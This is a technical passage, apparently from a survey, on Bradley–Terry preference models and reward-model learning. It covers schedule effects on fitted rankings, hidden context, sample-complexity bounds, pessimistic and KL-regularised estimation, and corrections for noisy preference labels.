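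Other tests check directly for contradictions around cycles. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) fitted the BTL model to 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fit. The real votes were too inconsistent to have come from any single set of scores, at the 1% significance level. When language models make the choices, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rejects SST for nearly all combinations of model and dataset.

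With enough data, a test can reject the Bradley–Terry model because of a deviation too small to matter. It is more useful to ask what the fitted scores mean when the model is wrong.

### Why a round robin gives the Borda order

In a round robin, the MLE ranks items by their number of wins, because it matches expected wins to observed wins and an item's expected wins rise with its fitted score. This depends only on the fitted model, so it holds however the comparisons were generated. As the number of comparisons per pair grows, each item's share of wins approaches its Borda score, so the fitted order becomes the Borda order.

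A ridge penalty does not change this, because the term it adds to the expected wins also rises with the score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result in this form for learning from human preferences.

Under SST, the Borda order is the true order, because a better item is at least as likely as a worse one to beat any given opponent. A round robin therefore gives the right order even if the logistic curve is wrong. Without SST, the Borda order can place an item below one that it beats more than half the time.

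### When the schedule decides the winner

Suppose that 60% of voters rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 100%. There is no cycle, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) fails because it requires A to beat C at least as often as B does.

The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. In a round robin, the MLE therefore puts B first, 0.31 above A. The table compares this fit with one where A meets B ten times as often as either meets C, assuming unlimited data in both cases.

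| Result | True share | Fitted, round robin | Fitted, A and B meet ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 58% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 78% |

In the second schedule, A comes first by 0.31. The voters are the same, and only the mix of questions has changed.

To find where the order switches, let A and B meet m times for every meeting of either with C, and suppose that their fitted scores are equal. Each should then win half of their meetings, and both should beat C with the same probability s. Matching expected and observed wins gives

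0.5m + s = 0.6m + 0.6 for A, and 0.5m + s = 0.4m + 1 for B.

Both equations hold only if m = 2, so B comes first if A and B meet less than twice as often as the other pairs, and A comes first if they meet more than twice as often.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general rule. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the scores that minimise

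Σ (share of comparisons between i and j) × KL(true win probability, fitted win probability),

where the sum runs over pairs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they agree. If the BTL model is true, some scores make every term zero, and the shares do not matter as long as the comparison graph is connected. If the model is wrong, some pairs must fit badly, and the shares determine which ones.

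In the round robin, B's perfect record against C raises B's score enough to outweigh the narrow majority for A over B. When A and B meet often enough, their head-to-head results outweigh their results against C. This agrees with *Differential Voting* (2026), where the BTL loss favours the majority's choice for a single pair but behaves like a Borda count when summed over many items.

If every pair has been compared at least a few times, the analyst can keep the schedule from affecting the target ranking by dividing each pair's term in the log-likelihood by the number of times that pair was compared. The target is then the Borda order, although rarely compared pairs make the estimate noisier.

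Whatever weighting we use, we must still decide which items to include. If we remove C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Including C in a round robin puts B first instead, even though C itself cannot come first under any of these schedules.

### The spectral method has a different target

The spectral method does not rank items by wins, even in a round robin. For the same population, its weights for A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : 1.08 : 0.25. B is still first, but only 0.08 above A on the score scale.

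The two estimators can disagree, depending on the size of the majority. Suppose a share q of voters rank A over B over C, and the rest rank B over C over A. With unlimited data from a round robin, the MLE puts A first when q exceeds 66.7%, and the spectral method does so when q exceeds 61.8%. With a 64% majority, the MLE therefore puts B first, while the spectral method puts A first.

Makur and Singh (2024) prove that the spectral and Borda orders can disagree even when the typical misfit over all pairs is only of order 1/√n. In their example, all items are equal except two. One loses 58% of its comparisons with half of the other items, and the other loses nearly all of its comparisons with 8% of them. These two have almost the same Borda score, so the orders disagree about a near-tie.

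### Hidden context in human preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data used to fit the scores, such as who is answering, which criterion they apply, or when they answer. Pooling answers across these contexts produces the same kind of mixture as the 60% and 40% above.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted scores therefore favour such answers, although mentioning the grant would help the low-income minority far more than it would inconvenience everyone else.

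A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose that 60% of people value answers A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. A's average value is 6, the highest of the three, and B's is 1.4. If instead the majority's values are 2, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 0, 10 and 1, B's average is 4.6 and A's is 1.2. The votes are identical in both cases, so no estimator can rank A and B correctly by average value in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no estimator can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

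The first set of values also illustrates their result that the BTL order can differ from the order of average values even when the majority prefers the item with the higher average in every pair. The round-robin fit still puts B first. The two orders do match if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same reasonably regular distribution for every item. That assumption is plausible for careless errors, but not for groups with opposed interests.

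Voters can also benefit from misstating their preferences when Borda scores decide the winner. If everyone in the 60% group, whose favourite is A, falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6.

To measure the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models, which score a chatbot's responses, on a public dataset with two kinds of labels. For half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half the less harmful one. The reward models' input did not include which criterion applied. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of helpfulness.

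| Training data | Harmful response preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then fitted a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that a response is good by one criterion and bad by another. Ranking each response by the low end of its distribution reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13.4%, and agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%. The method did not require data on which criterion each person had used.

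Some ways of collecting data make the BTL model true by construction. Pukdee and colleagues show that this happens when the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad source. The model fits perfectly, but the scores describe the two generators, so they reflect human preferences only to the extent that the choice of generators does.

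### Counting wins without a model

One can also estimate the Borda order directly by counting wins. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that picking the K items with the most wins is optimal up to a constant factor, without any assumption about the win probabilities. They use a random schedule in which each pair has L possible comparisons, each of which occurs with probability p.

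Their condition concerns the difference between the Borda scores of the K-th and (K+1)-th items. If this is at least

8√(log n / (npL)),

counting fails to find the right K items with probability at most 1/n¹⁴. If the difference may be as small as a seventh of the square root, every method fails with probability at least 1/7 for some set of win probabilities. This lower bound holds even if the analyst knows that the BTL model is true. Assuming the model can therefore save at most a constant factor in the worst case.

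The constants in the guarantee and the lower bound differ widely. For 1,000 items of similar strength, a score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a Borda gap of about 0.025. The guarantee then requires about 350 million comparisons, while the lower bound shows only that fewer than about 113,000 are too few.

A large-sample calculation gives a better idea of how much accuracy counting loses when the BTL model is true. In a round robin it loses none, since the MLE gives the same order. If every comparison is with a new random opponent, some items happen to meet stronger opponents than others, and only the MLE corrects for this. For an item in the middle of a field with evenly spread scores, ranking by share of wins needs the following number of extra comparisons to match the MLE's accuracy.

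| Dynamic range | Extra comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 153% |

Ranking by total wins is less accurate than ranking by share of wins if some items have more comparisons than others. In a sparse random schedule, the uneven number of comparisons alone roughly doubles the variance of total wins for an item that wins half the time.

Counting therefore depends on a balanced schedule. Suppose that 100 essays with scores spread over a range of 2 have about 20 opponents each, and that assessors compare each matched pair 100 times. Under counting, chance differences in opponents' strength leave a standard error of about 0.12 in an average essay's score, however often assessors repeat the comparisons. The MLE's standard error is about 0.05 and falls further with more repetitions. In the extreme case, the schedule always matches items of equal strength, so every item wins about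 half of its comparisons and counting cannot distinguish the best from the worst.

Shah and Wainwright compared counting with Spectral MLE, Chen and Suh's two-stage algorithm, in simulations with 500 items and K = 125. Both found the top items every time when the data followed the BTL or Thurstone model. Counting also succeeded in three settings that violated these models, where Spectral MLE often or always failed:

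- a single item that always beat the top quarter of the field and always lost to the rest
- two groups of voters with opposite BTL preferences
- win probabilities that satisfied SST but fitted no score model

These failures show a weakness in Spectral MLE, which starts from spectral weights and only partly corrects them, rather than in maximum likelihood itself. The simulations used a round robin, where the exact MLE orders the items by wins, so it would have succeeded whenever counting did. They also defined the right answer by Borda score, which is the quantity that counting estimates.

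Counting also did better than Spectral MLE on three datasets where the right answers were known independently. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared distances between cities, the pitch of piano notes, and numbers of spelling mistakes. Counting placed fewer wrong items in the top quarter, but the datasets had only 8 to 16 items and 184 to 408 comparisons each.

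### Raters who differ

Counting and the BTL model both pool the answers of all raters. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, assume instead that there is one true order and that each rater is more likely than not to order any two items correctly. The probabilities can differ freely between raters and pairs, so one rater may be right 95% of the time and another 51%.

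The maximum-score estimator chooses the order with the most agreements minus disagreements with the raters' comparisons. It only compares items within a rater's own list, so it does not matter if one rater is stricter than another. With unlimited data, the true order scores highest because it matches the more likely answer in every pair. Pairs that are compared more often count more toward the score, but this does not change which order is best.

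In the 60–40 population, the maximum-score estimator puts A first under every schedule that includes all three pairs, if each comparison comes from a new random voter. It follows the majority in each pair, whereas the Borda order also accounts for the margins. Neither rule is correct for every purpose, but the maximum-score ranking has the advantage of not depending on how often each pair is compared.

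The assumption fits raters of unequal reliability better than raters with opposed tastes. If the same people answer many questions, the 40% who consistently prefer B to A violate it. When the pooled majorities form a cycle, there is no true order to recover, and the order the estimators return can again depend on the schedule.

For N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the share of pairs in the wrong order is at most of order

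n log n / (Nq²),

where q is the smallest difference, over raters and pairs, between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. This matches the minimax rate up to a logarithm. With 1,000 items, a million comparisons and every answer at least 75% likely to be right, q is 0.5 and the formula gives 2.8% if the constant is 1. If some answers are right only 50.25% of the time, as for BTL items spaced 0.01 apart, q is 0.005 and the bound exceeds 100%.

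Finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large dataset. Zhang and Chen use an approximate algorithm, which the theorem does not cover. In their simulations, it was much more accurate than existing methods when raters differed and some pairs were compared more often than others, and it remained competitive when the BTL model was true.

### The case for keeping the BTL model

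The BTL model's small number of parameters helps most when data are sparse. Fang and colleagues note that methods ranking directly from the observed results do not use the indirect information from chains of comparisons. With 100 essays and 1,000 comparisons, about four fifths of the pairs are never compared, so an estimator that uses only direct results has little evidence about them.

The estimated order is also more reliable than the estimated probabilities. In a balanced schedule, SST is enough to recover the right order, whereas correct probabilities require the exact logistic formula. In an unbalanced schedule, SST does not guarantee the right order. In the previous section's example with random reversals, the win probabilities satisfied SST, but the fit put a weaker item above a stronger one because some pairs never met.

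When the BTL model is wrong, it can misstate probabilities while getting the order nearly right. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes comparing chatbots and found that the model understates how decisively people choose between closely related ones. For two versions of the same chatbot, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied, so a predicted win probability of 70% should have been 76%. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in these odds on new votes but barely changed the overall order.

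Other extensions relax different parts of the model. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) learns the S-shaped curve from the data and then ranks by Borda count. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) allows cycles but limits how complicated they can be. Its method predicted results better than existing methods for the computer game StarCraft II, where cycles matter, and was competitive with them in professional tennis, where transitivity largely holds.

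## How much comparison data does a reward model need?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores responses and is trained on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The amount of data it needs depends on how complicated the function is, and no longer directly on the number of responses. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, N comparisons determine reward differences with an error of order √(d/N), but only for pairs of responses like those in the data. For other pairs, the error can stay large however many comparisons of the same kind people add, so the response with the highest score may be poor.

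### From items to functions

HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, has about 160,000 comparisons of about 320,000 responses. If every response is an item, the comparison graph consists of about 160,000 separate pairs. A random graph of this size needs about 13 comparisons per response to be connected, and here each response has one. Without further assumptions, maximum likelihood puts the preferred response in each pair infinitely far above the other and leaves differences between responses in different pairs undetermined. It also cannot score new responses, although that is the purpose of a reward model.

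Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that this is the usual situation in training language models. They contrast it with a leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots using 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot.

More comparisons per prompt would connect the responses to that prompt, but not responses to different prompts. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward of 3 for an answer about cooking and 2 for an answer about tax law therefore doesn't mean that the first answer is better. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward model only has to choose between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would remove it, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent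 advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

To get any further, one has to assume that all scores come from one shared function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y. Response y then beats response y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), and a comparison about cookery can improve the scores of answers about tax law. In the simplest version, the reward is

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

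where φ(x, y) is a list of d known features and θ is a list of d unknown weights. For a language model, the features are usually the outputs of its second-to-last layer. Fitting the weights is logistic regression on the difference in features between the two responses. The ordinary BTL model is the special case with one feature per item, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others.

### The rate for linear rewards

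Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove an error bound for the MLE of these weights. They limit the size of the weights in advance, so that no two rewards can differ by more than some number R. The root-mean-square error in the reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data, is then with probability 1 − δ at most a constant times

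(1/σ′(R)) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / N).

The proof obtains the bound by dividing the slope of the log-likelihood at the true weights by its curvature. Random noise in the answers produces a slope of order √(d/N), because the noise can act in d different directions. The curvature is at least σ′(R) in every direction that the data cover, which limits how far the slope can move the maximum.

With 4,096 features and HH-RLHF's 160,000 comparisons, √(d/N) is 0.16. If the responses in each pair are about equally good, the large-sample error is twice this, or 0.32, which is enough to make a true win probability of 50% look like 58%. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

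The factor 1/σ′(R) grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is 4 when R is 0, 57 when R is 4 and about 3,000 when R is 8. For HH-RLHF with R = 4, the bound is about 9 if the constant is 1. But the true and estimated differences both lie between −4 and 4, so the error cannot exceed 8 anyway. The proof treats every comparison as if it were the least informative one possible, so the real error should be much smaller. (The lemma as printed has R/2 in place of R, but its proof uses R.)

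Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early model, OpenAI split each such ranking into all its pairs and fitted the BTL model to them. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method is sound, although fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the whole rankings gives estimates with smaller variance in large samples.

### When the data miss a direction

An average over the pairs in the data hides errors on other pairs. Let Σ be the d × d matrix that averages the products of feature differences over all comparisons. If two responses differ by v in their features, the estimated difference in their rewards has a large-sample variance of about

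4 vᵀΣ⁻¹v / N,

again assuming that the compared responses are about equally good. With one feature per item, vᵀΣ⁻¹v / N is exactly the effective resistance between two items. A direction in which the compared responses rarely differ is the counterpart of a bottleneck in the comparison graph.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with two features where this ruins the choice of response. Suppose that repeating the user's question lowers a response's reward by 1 and using a list raises it by 0.1.

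| Response | Repeats the question | Uses a list | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

Annotators compare A with B 999 times and B with C once, and never compare D with anything. The comparisons of A with B give an estimate of the effect of a list with a standard error of 0.06. This estimate also applies to D, which differs from C in the same way that A differs from B. The estimated effect of repeating the question depends on the single comparison of B with C. B wins that comparison with probability 27%, in which case the estimate is the largest positive value that the analyst's limit allows.

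If the limit is 2, A now has the highest estimated reward, about 2.1, but choosing it gives 1.0 less true reward than choosing D. More comparisons of A with B don't help, so the probability of this failure stays at 27% however large the dataset grows. The root-mean-square error over the pairs in the data is about 0.11 and still tends to zero.

### Pessimistic estimates

Zhu and colleagues fix this by ranking responses on a cautious estimate instead of the best estimate. They take all weights that are reasonably consistent with the data and score each choice of responses by the lowest value that any of these weights gives it. In effect, this subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each response's estimated lead over a reference response. The table shows the result when B has won its comparison with C, C is the reference and the multiple is 2.

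| Response | Estimated lead over C | Standard error | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.0 | −1.9 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

The rule picks C, which is only 0.1 worse than D. With ten times as many comparisons of A with B, D's standard error falls to 0.02 and the rule picks D.

In general, the loss from the pessimistic choice is at most a constant times the product of the error bound above and a coverage factor Λ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the difference in average features between the best responses and the reference. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(d/N), so the dependence on coverage is unavoidable.

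The choice of reference matters a great deal. In the example, Λ is about 1 with C as the reference but 32 with B. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference, which here means B. With B as the reference, the cautious rule would keep A or B even when C had won the comparison, because a single result is never enough to show that C is better. It would lose at least 1.0 every time, whereas the plain estimate makes that mistake only 27% of the time.

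Choosing better pairs to compare is more efficient than collecting more of the same comparisons. Moving 100 of the comparisons between A and B to B and C would reduce the standard error for repeating the question to about 0.22, while raising the standard error for lists only from 0.063 to 0.067. Zhu and colleagues describe a general strategy of this kind, which always selects next the pair whose difference the earlier comparisons cover worst.

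The exact pessimistic rule is impractical for a neural network. Developers usually train the language model with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as justifying such penalties.

### When greedy choices are safe

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with this penalty, pessimism is unnecessary. They study a language model, or policy, that maximises

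average reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where the reference policy is the model before this training and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(ηr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. No response's probability can therefore change by more than a factor of e^η. A policy that can jump to the response with the highest estimate loses in proportion to the error in the rewards, but this smoother policy loses only in proportion to the square of the error. Coming within ε of the best value takes a number of comparisons of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Pessimistic methods had already reached the same rate for this objective. Wu and colleagues reach it by simply inserting the maximum-likelihood rewards into the formula.

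The guarantee still requires the data to cover the responses that the reference policy tends to produce. In the example, a reference policy that picks each of the four responses equally often has an average reward of −0.45. If B has won its comparison with C and η is 1, the formula shifts probability to A and B, and the average falls to −0.83. The theorem does not apply here because nobody compared D with another response.

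The penalty also has to be strong, because the number of comparisons the theorem requires contains the factor ηe^(2η+1). With about 1,100 candidate reward functions and perfect coverage, the theorem requires about 120,000 comparisons to come within 0.01 of the best value with 95% probability when η is 1, and 1.8 billion when η is 5. In small simulations with six possible responses, where the data arrived during training, the greedy method did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses.

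### Results from 2025 and 2026 for richer rewards

Limiting the weights in advance can determine the result, as it did for the effect of repeating the question. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, remove this limit. For any fixed set of comparison questions and a utility that is linear in its parameters, they show how many answers are enough for the ordinary MLE to be finite and unique with high probability. With enough additional data, its error reaches the minimax rate up to logarithmic and constant factors. They also split the error into random noise, a bias and a small remainder, as Han and colleagues did for item scores. Apart from a basic requirement for the MLE to stay near the truth, the amount of data needed depends on how the uncertainty is spread over all directions, and no longer on the worst direction alone.

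If only a few features matter, it should be possible to learn the reward from fewer comparisons. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. At most d₀ features have an effect, but the analyst does not know which ones, and there may be more features than comparisons. The weights are identifiable if and only if the data can separate the effects of every set of 2d₀ features from each other and from the individual score that the model gives each item. The condition uses 2d₀ because two candidate solutions with d₀ features each can differ in up to 2d₀ weights. The theorem does not cover a dataset like HH-RLHF, because the model includes these item scores and needs a well-connected comparison graph.

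Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, combine item scores with a neural network that describes the circumstances of each comparison. Up to logarithms, both parts have an error of at most order

N^(−s/(2s+d)) + √(n/N),

where n is the number of items, d is the number of inputs to the network and s measures how smooth the true function is. For 100 chatbots and a million comparisons, the second term is 0.01. With responses as items, n is 2N and the term is stuck at √2, however much data there is. A reward model therefore has to do without separate item scores.

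For a neural reward function alone, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the average loss from choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. The bound is of order

N^(−s/((d+2s)(3−2a))),

where a, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely the best response is nearly tied with another. At a = 0 there is no restriction on near-ties, and as a approaches 1 they become very rare. The table uses d = 10 and s = 2 for the neural rates.

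| Reward function | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4 times as much |
| Neural, near-ties very rare (a close to 1) | 128 times as much |
| Neural, a = 0.5 | 16,000 times as much |
| Neural, no assumption about near-ties | 2 million times as much |

Clear preferences therefore matter much more for a flexible function than for a fixed list of items. The rates are too slow to be useful if d is the full number of features in a language model. With 4,096 features, halving the bound would take at least 2^2050 times as much data. The estimation error in the proof also grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for free text.

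Real reward models learn from far less data than this because they start from a trained language model, whose features already capture much of what people care about. The theorems don't account for this advantage because they assume nothing about the reward except that it is smooth. They also assume that the labels follow the stated preference model. For nonlinear rewards with a fixed number of parameters, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that does not shrink as N grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

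### Pairwise accuracy and the top response

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly, but a model with high accuracy can still pick the worst response. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 responses perfectly, except that it places the worst one first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, so its accuracy is 98%. A model that puts the best response first and ranks the rest from worst to best would pick the right response with an accuracy of only 2%.

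This resembles the difference between average and entrywise error for items, but the requirement is stricter for a reward model because training favors responses that the model scores too highly. In best-of-16 sampling, a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. If all 16 are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the winner's score is too high by about 1.8 standard errors on average. A search over every possible combination of d features could find an error about √d times the typical size, which is 64 times for 4,096 features. Among 1,000 separate items, the largest error would be three or four times the typical size.

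Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above average, so it has little to learn from when all the likely responses have nearly the same score, even if their order is perfect. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order 1/(variance)^(1/3), where the variance is that of the scores over the policy's own responses. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this lower bound ten times larger.

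They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also built a sixth that kept the stand-in's exact ranking but put the scores closer together. The table shows four of the six.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Reward variance |
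|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

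The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to make the point. Razin and colleagues found that in longer training, low accuracy caused the true reward to level off sooner and could cause it to fall. The table also shows that the choice of test responses matters, because the model that scored best of the five trained ones on the dataset was the worst on the responses it would actually have to judge.

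In another experiment, the same researchers used four public reward models to train several language models, and the most effective reward model was not always the same one. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true reward.

For best-of-N sampling, variance does not matter because only the order of the scores affects the choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this use than a pairwise benchmark, because most of its 1,865 prompts require the reward model to find the one correct response among four. A model that judged each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would succeed 73% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench,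 which used pairs, though the new prompts are also harder. The best one reached 84% overall but only 66% on following precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with the quality of best-of-N choices. The scores were less predictive of results in reinforcement learning, which could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models, even if the reward model scored high.

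Benchmarks of individual users' preferences predict response quality less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models' rankings on three such benchmarks with the quality of the resulting responses.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-N | Rank correlation with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
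| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

All six correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

### Which results for items carry over

Several results for items hold for linear rewards with little change, because the two problems have the same likelihood. The MLE for items makes each item's expected wins equal its observed wins, and the MLE for linear rewards likewise makes each feature's expected total among the preferred responses equal its observed total, as long as no limit on the weights is binding.

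| Result for items | For a reward model |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between very unequal items provide little information | Holds |
| Effective resistance determines the error in a difference | Holds for linear rewards in large samples, with vᵀΣ⁻¹v / N as the resistance |
| If the model is wrong, the choice of pairs affects the fitted order | Holds |
| Finding the top K takes about n log n / Δ² comparisons | Does not hold, since features and coverage matter instead of n |
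| A round robin gives the Borda order | Does not hold in general, since a few shared weights cannot match every response's wins |
| Rank Centrality needs the optimal order of comparisons | Does not apply, since the random walk never leaves the pair where it starts |
| A small average error does not guarantee the right winner | Holds as a warning, but the entrywise bounds for items do not extend to responses that nobody compared |

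As with items, extra comparisons cannot increase the large-sample variance in any direction if the linear model is correct. But if the features leave out something people care about, a large batch of similar comparisons can make the fit worse for all other comparisons.

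## What do wrong labels do to a learned reward model?

Random label errors shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. Developers who know the error rate ε can remove this bias with a corrected loss, but the estimation error then grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε). Deliberately false labels do more lasting damage, because the proven error bounds contain a term that more data does not reduce. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes it hard to tell a false label from honest disagreement.

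### How often labels disagree

People often disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 59% for pairs where they had first found one response only slightly better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), new human labels matched carefully verified ones 76% to 81% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants agreed with only 56% of the labels they saw from HH-RLHF, the dataset of 160,000 comparisons in the previous section.

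These figures are not error rates, because two answers can differ even if nobody makes a mistake. Under the BTL model, two independent answers to the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance of choosing the better response. With p = 0.8, they agree 68% of the time, as in the repeated test. Ordinary maximum likelihood already allows for this randomness.

Honest disagreement also includes differences in taste, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can erase them. An error is a label that does not match what the annotator meant, for example because of a misclick or a software bug. According to Wu, fixing a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Poisoning means choosing false labels to change the trained model.

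Estimates of the error rate depend heavily on the method. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) flagged 1.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF as outliers, and 10.8% in a dataset of summaries. In *RLTHF* (2025), 25% of the HH-RLHF labels and 20% of those for summaries differed from a model's. Reversing those labels improved the language models trained on the data, which suggests that many were wrong, but reversal also makes the data more consistent and so easier to learn. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the rate at 3.6% for HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset.

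The highest rates of wrong labels come from robot control. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 55% and 60% of the human labels in two datasets contradicted the task's true reward. No method that assumes most labels are right can handle rates above one half. But people may have judged the movements by something other than that reward.

### Smoothing and correction

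Let t be the estimated reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The ordinary loss is ℓ(t) = −log σ(t). Suppose each label has the same known probability ε < 1/2 of being reversed.

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain and uses the loss

(1 − ε)ℓ(t) + εℓ(−t).

A corrected loss c(t) should instead equal the clean loss on average over the random reversals. Whichever response is truly preferred, this requires

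(1 − ε)c(t) + εc(−t) = ℓ(t)

(1 − ε)c(−t) + εc(t) = ℓ(−t).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε, the second by ε, and subtracting gives

c(t) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(t) − εℓ(−t)] / (1 − 2ε).

Since ℓ(−t) = ℓ(t) + t, the smoothed loss is ℓ(t) + εt and the corrected loss is ℓ(t) − εt/(1 − 2ε). Smoothing therefore penalises large reward differences, while the correction encourages them. The table shows what each loss recovers with unlimited data when ε is 20%.

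| Loss | True preference 60% | True preference 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 74% |
| Smoothed | 54% | 64% |
| Corrected | 60% | 90% |

Smoothing shrinks an estimate that the label errors have already shrunk, which moves it further from the truth. However, it keeps the rewards finite when a flexible model could fit every label perfectly. The corrected loss, by contrast, falls without limit as t grows. With one label per pair, a neural network can keep lowering this loss by exaggerating every difference, so training needs some other restraint.

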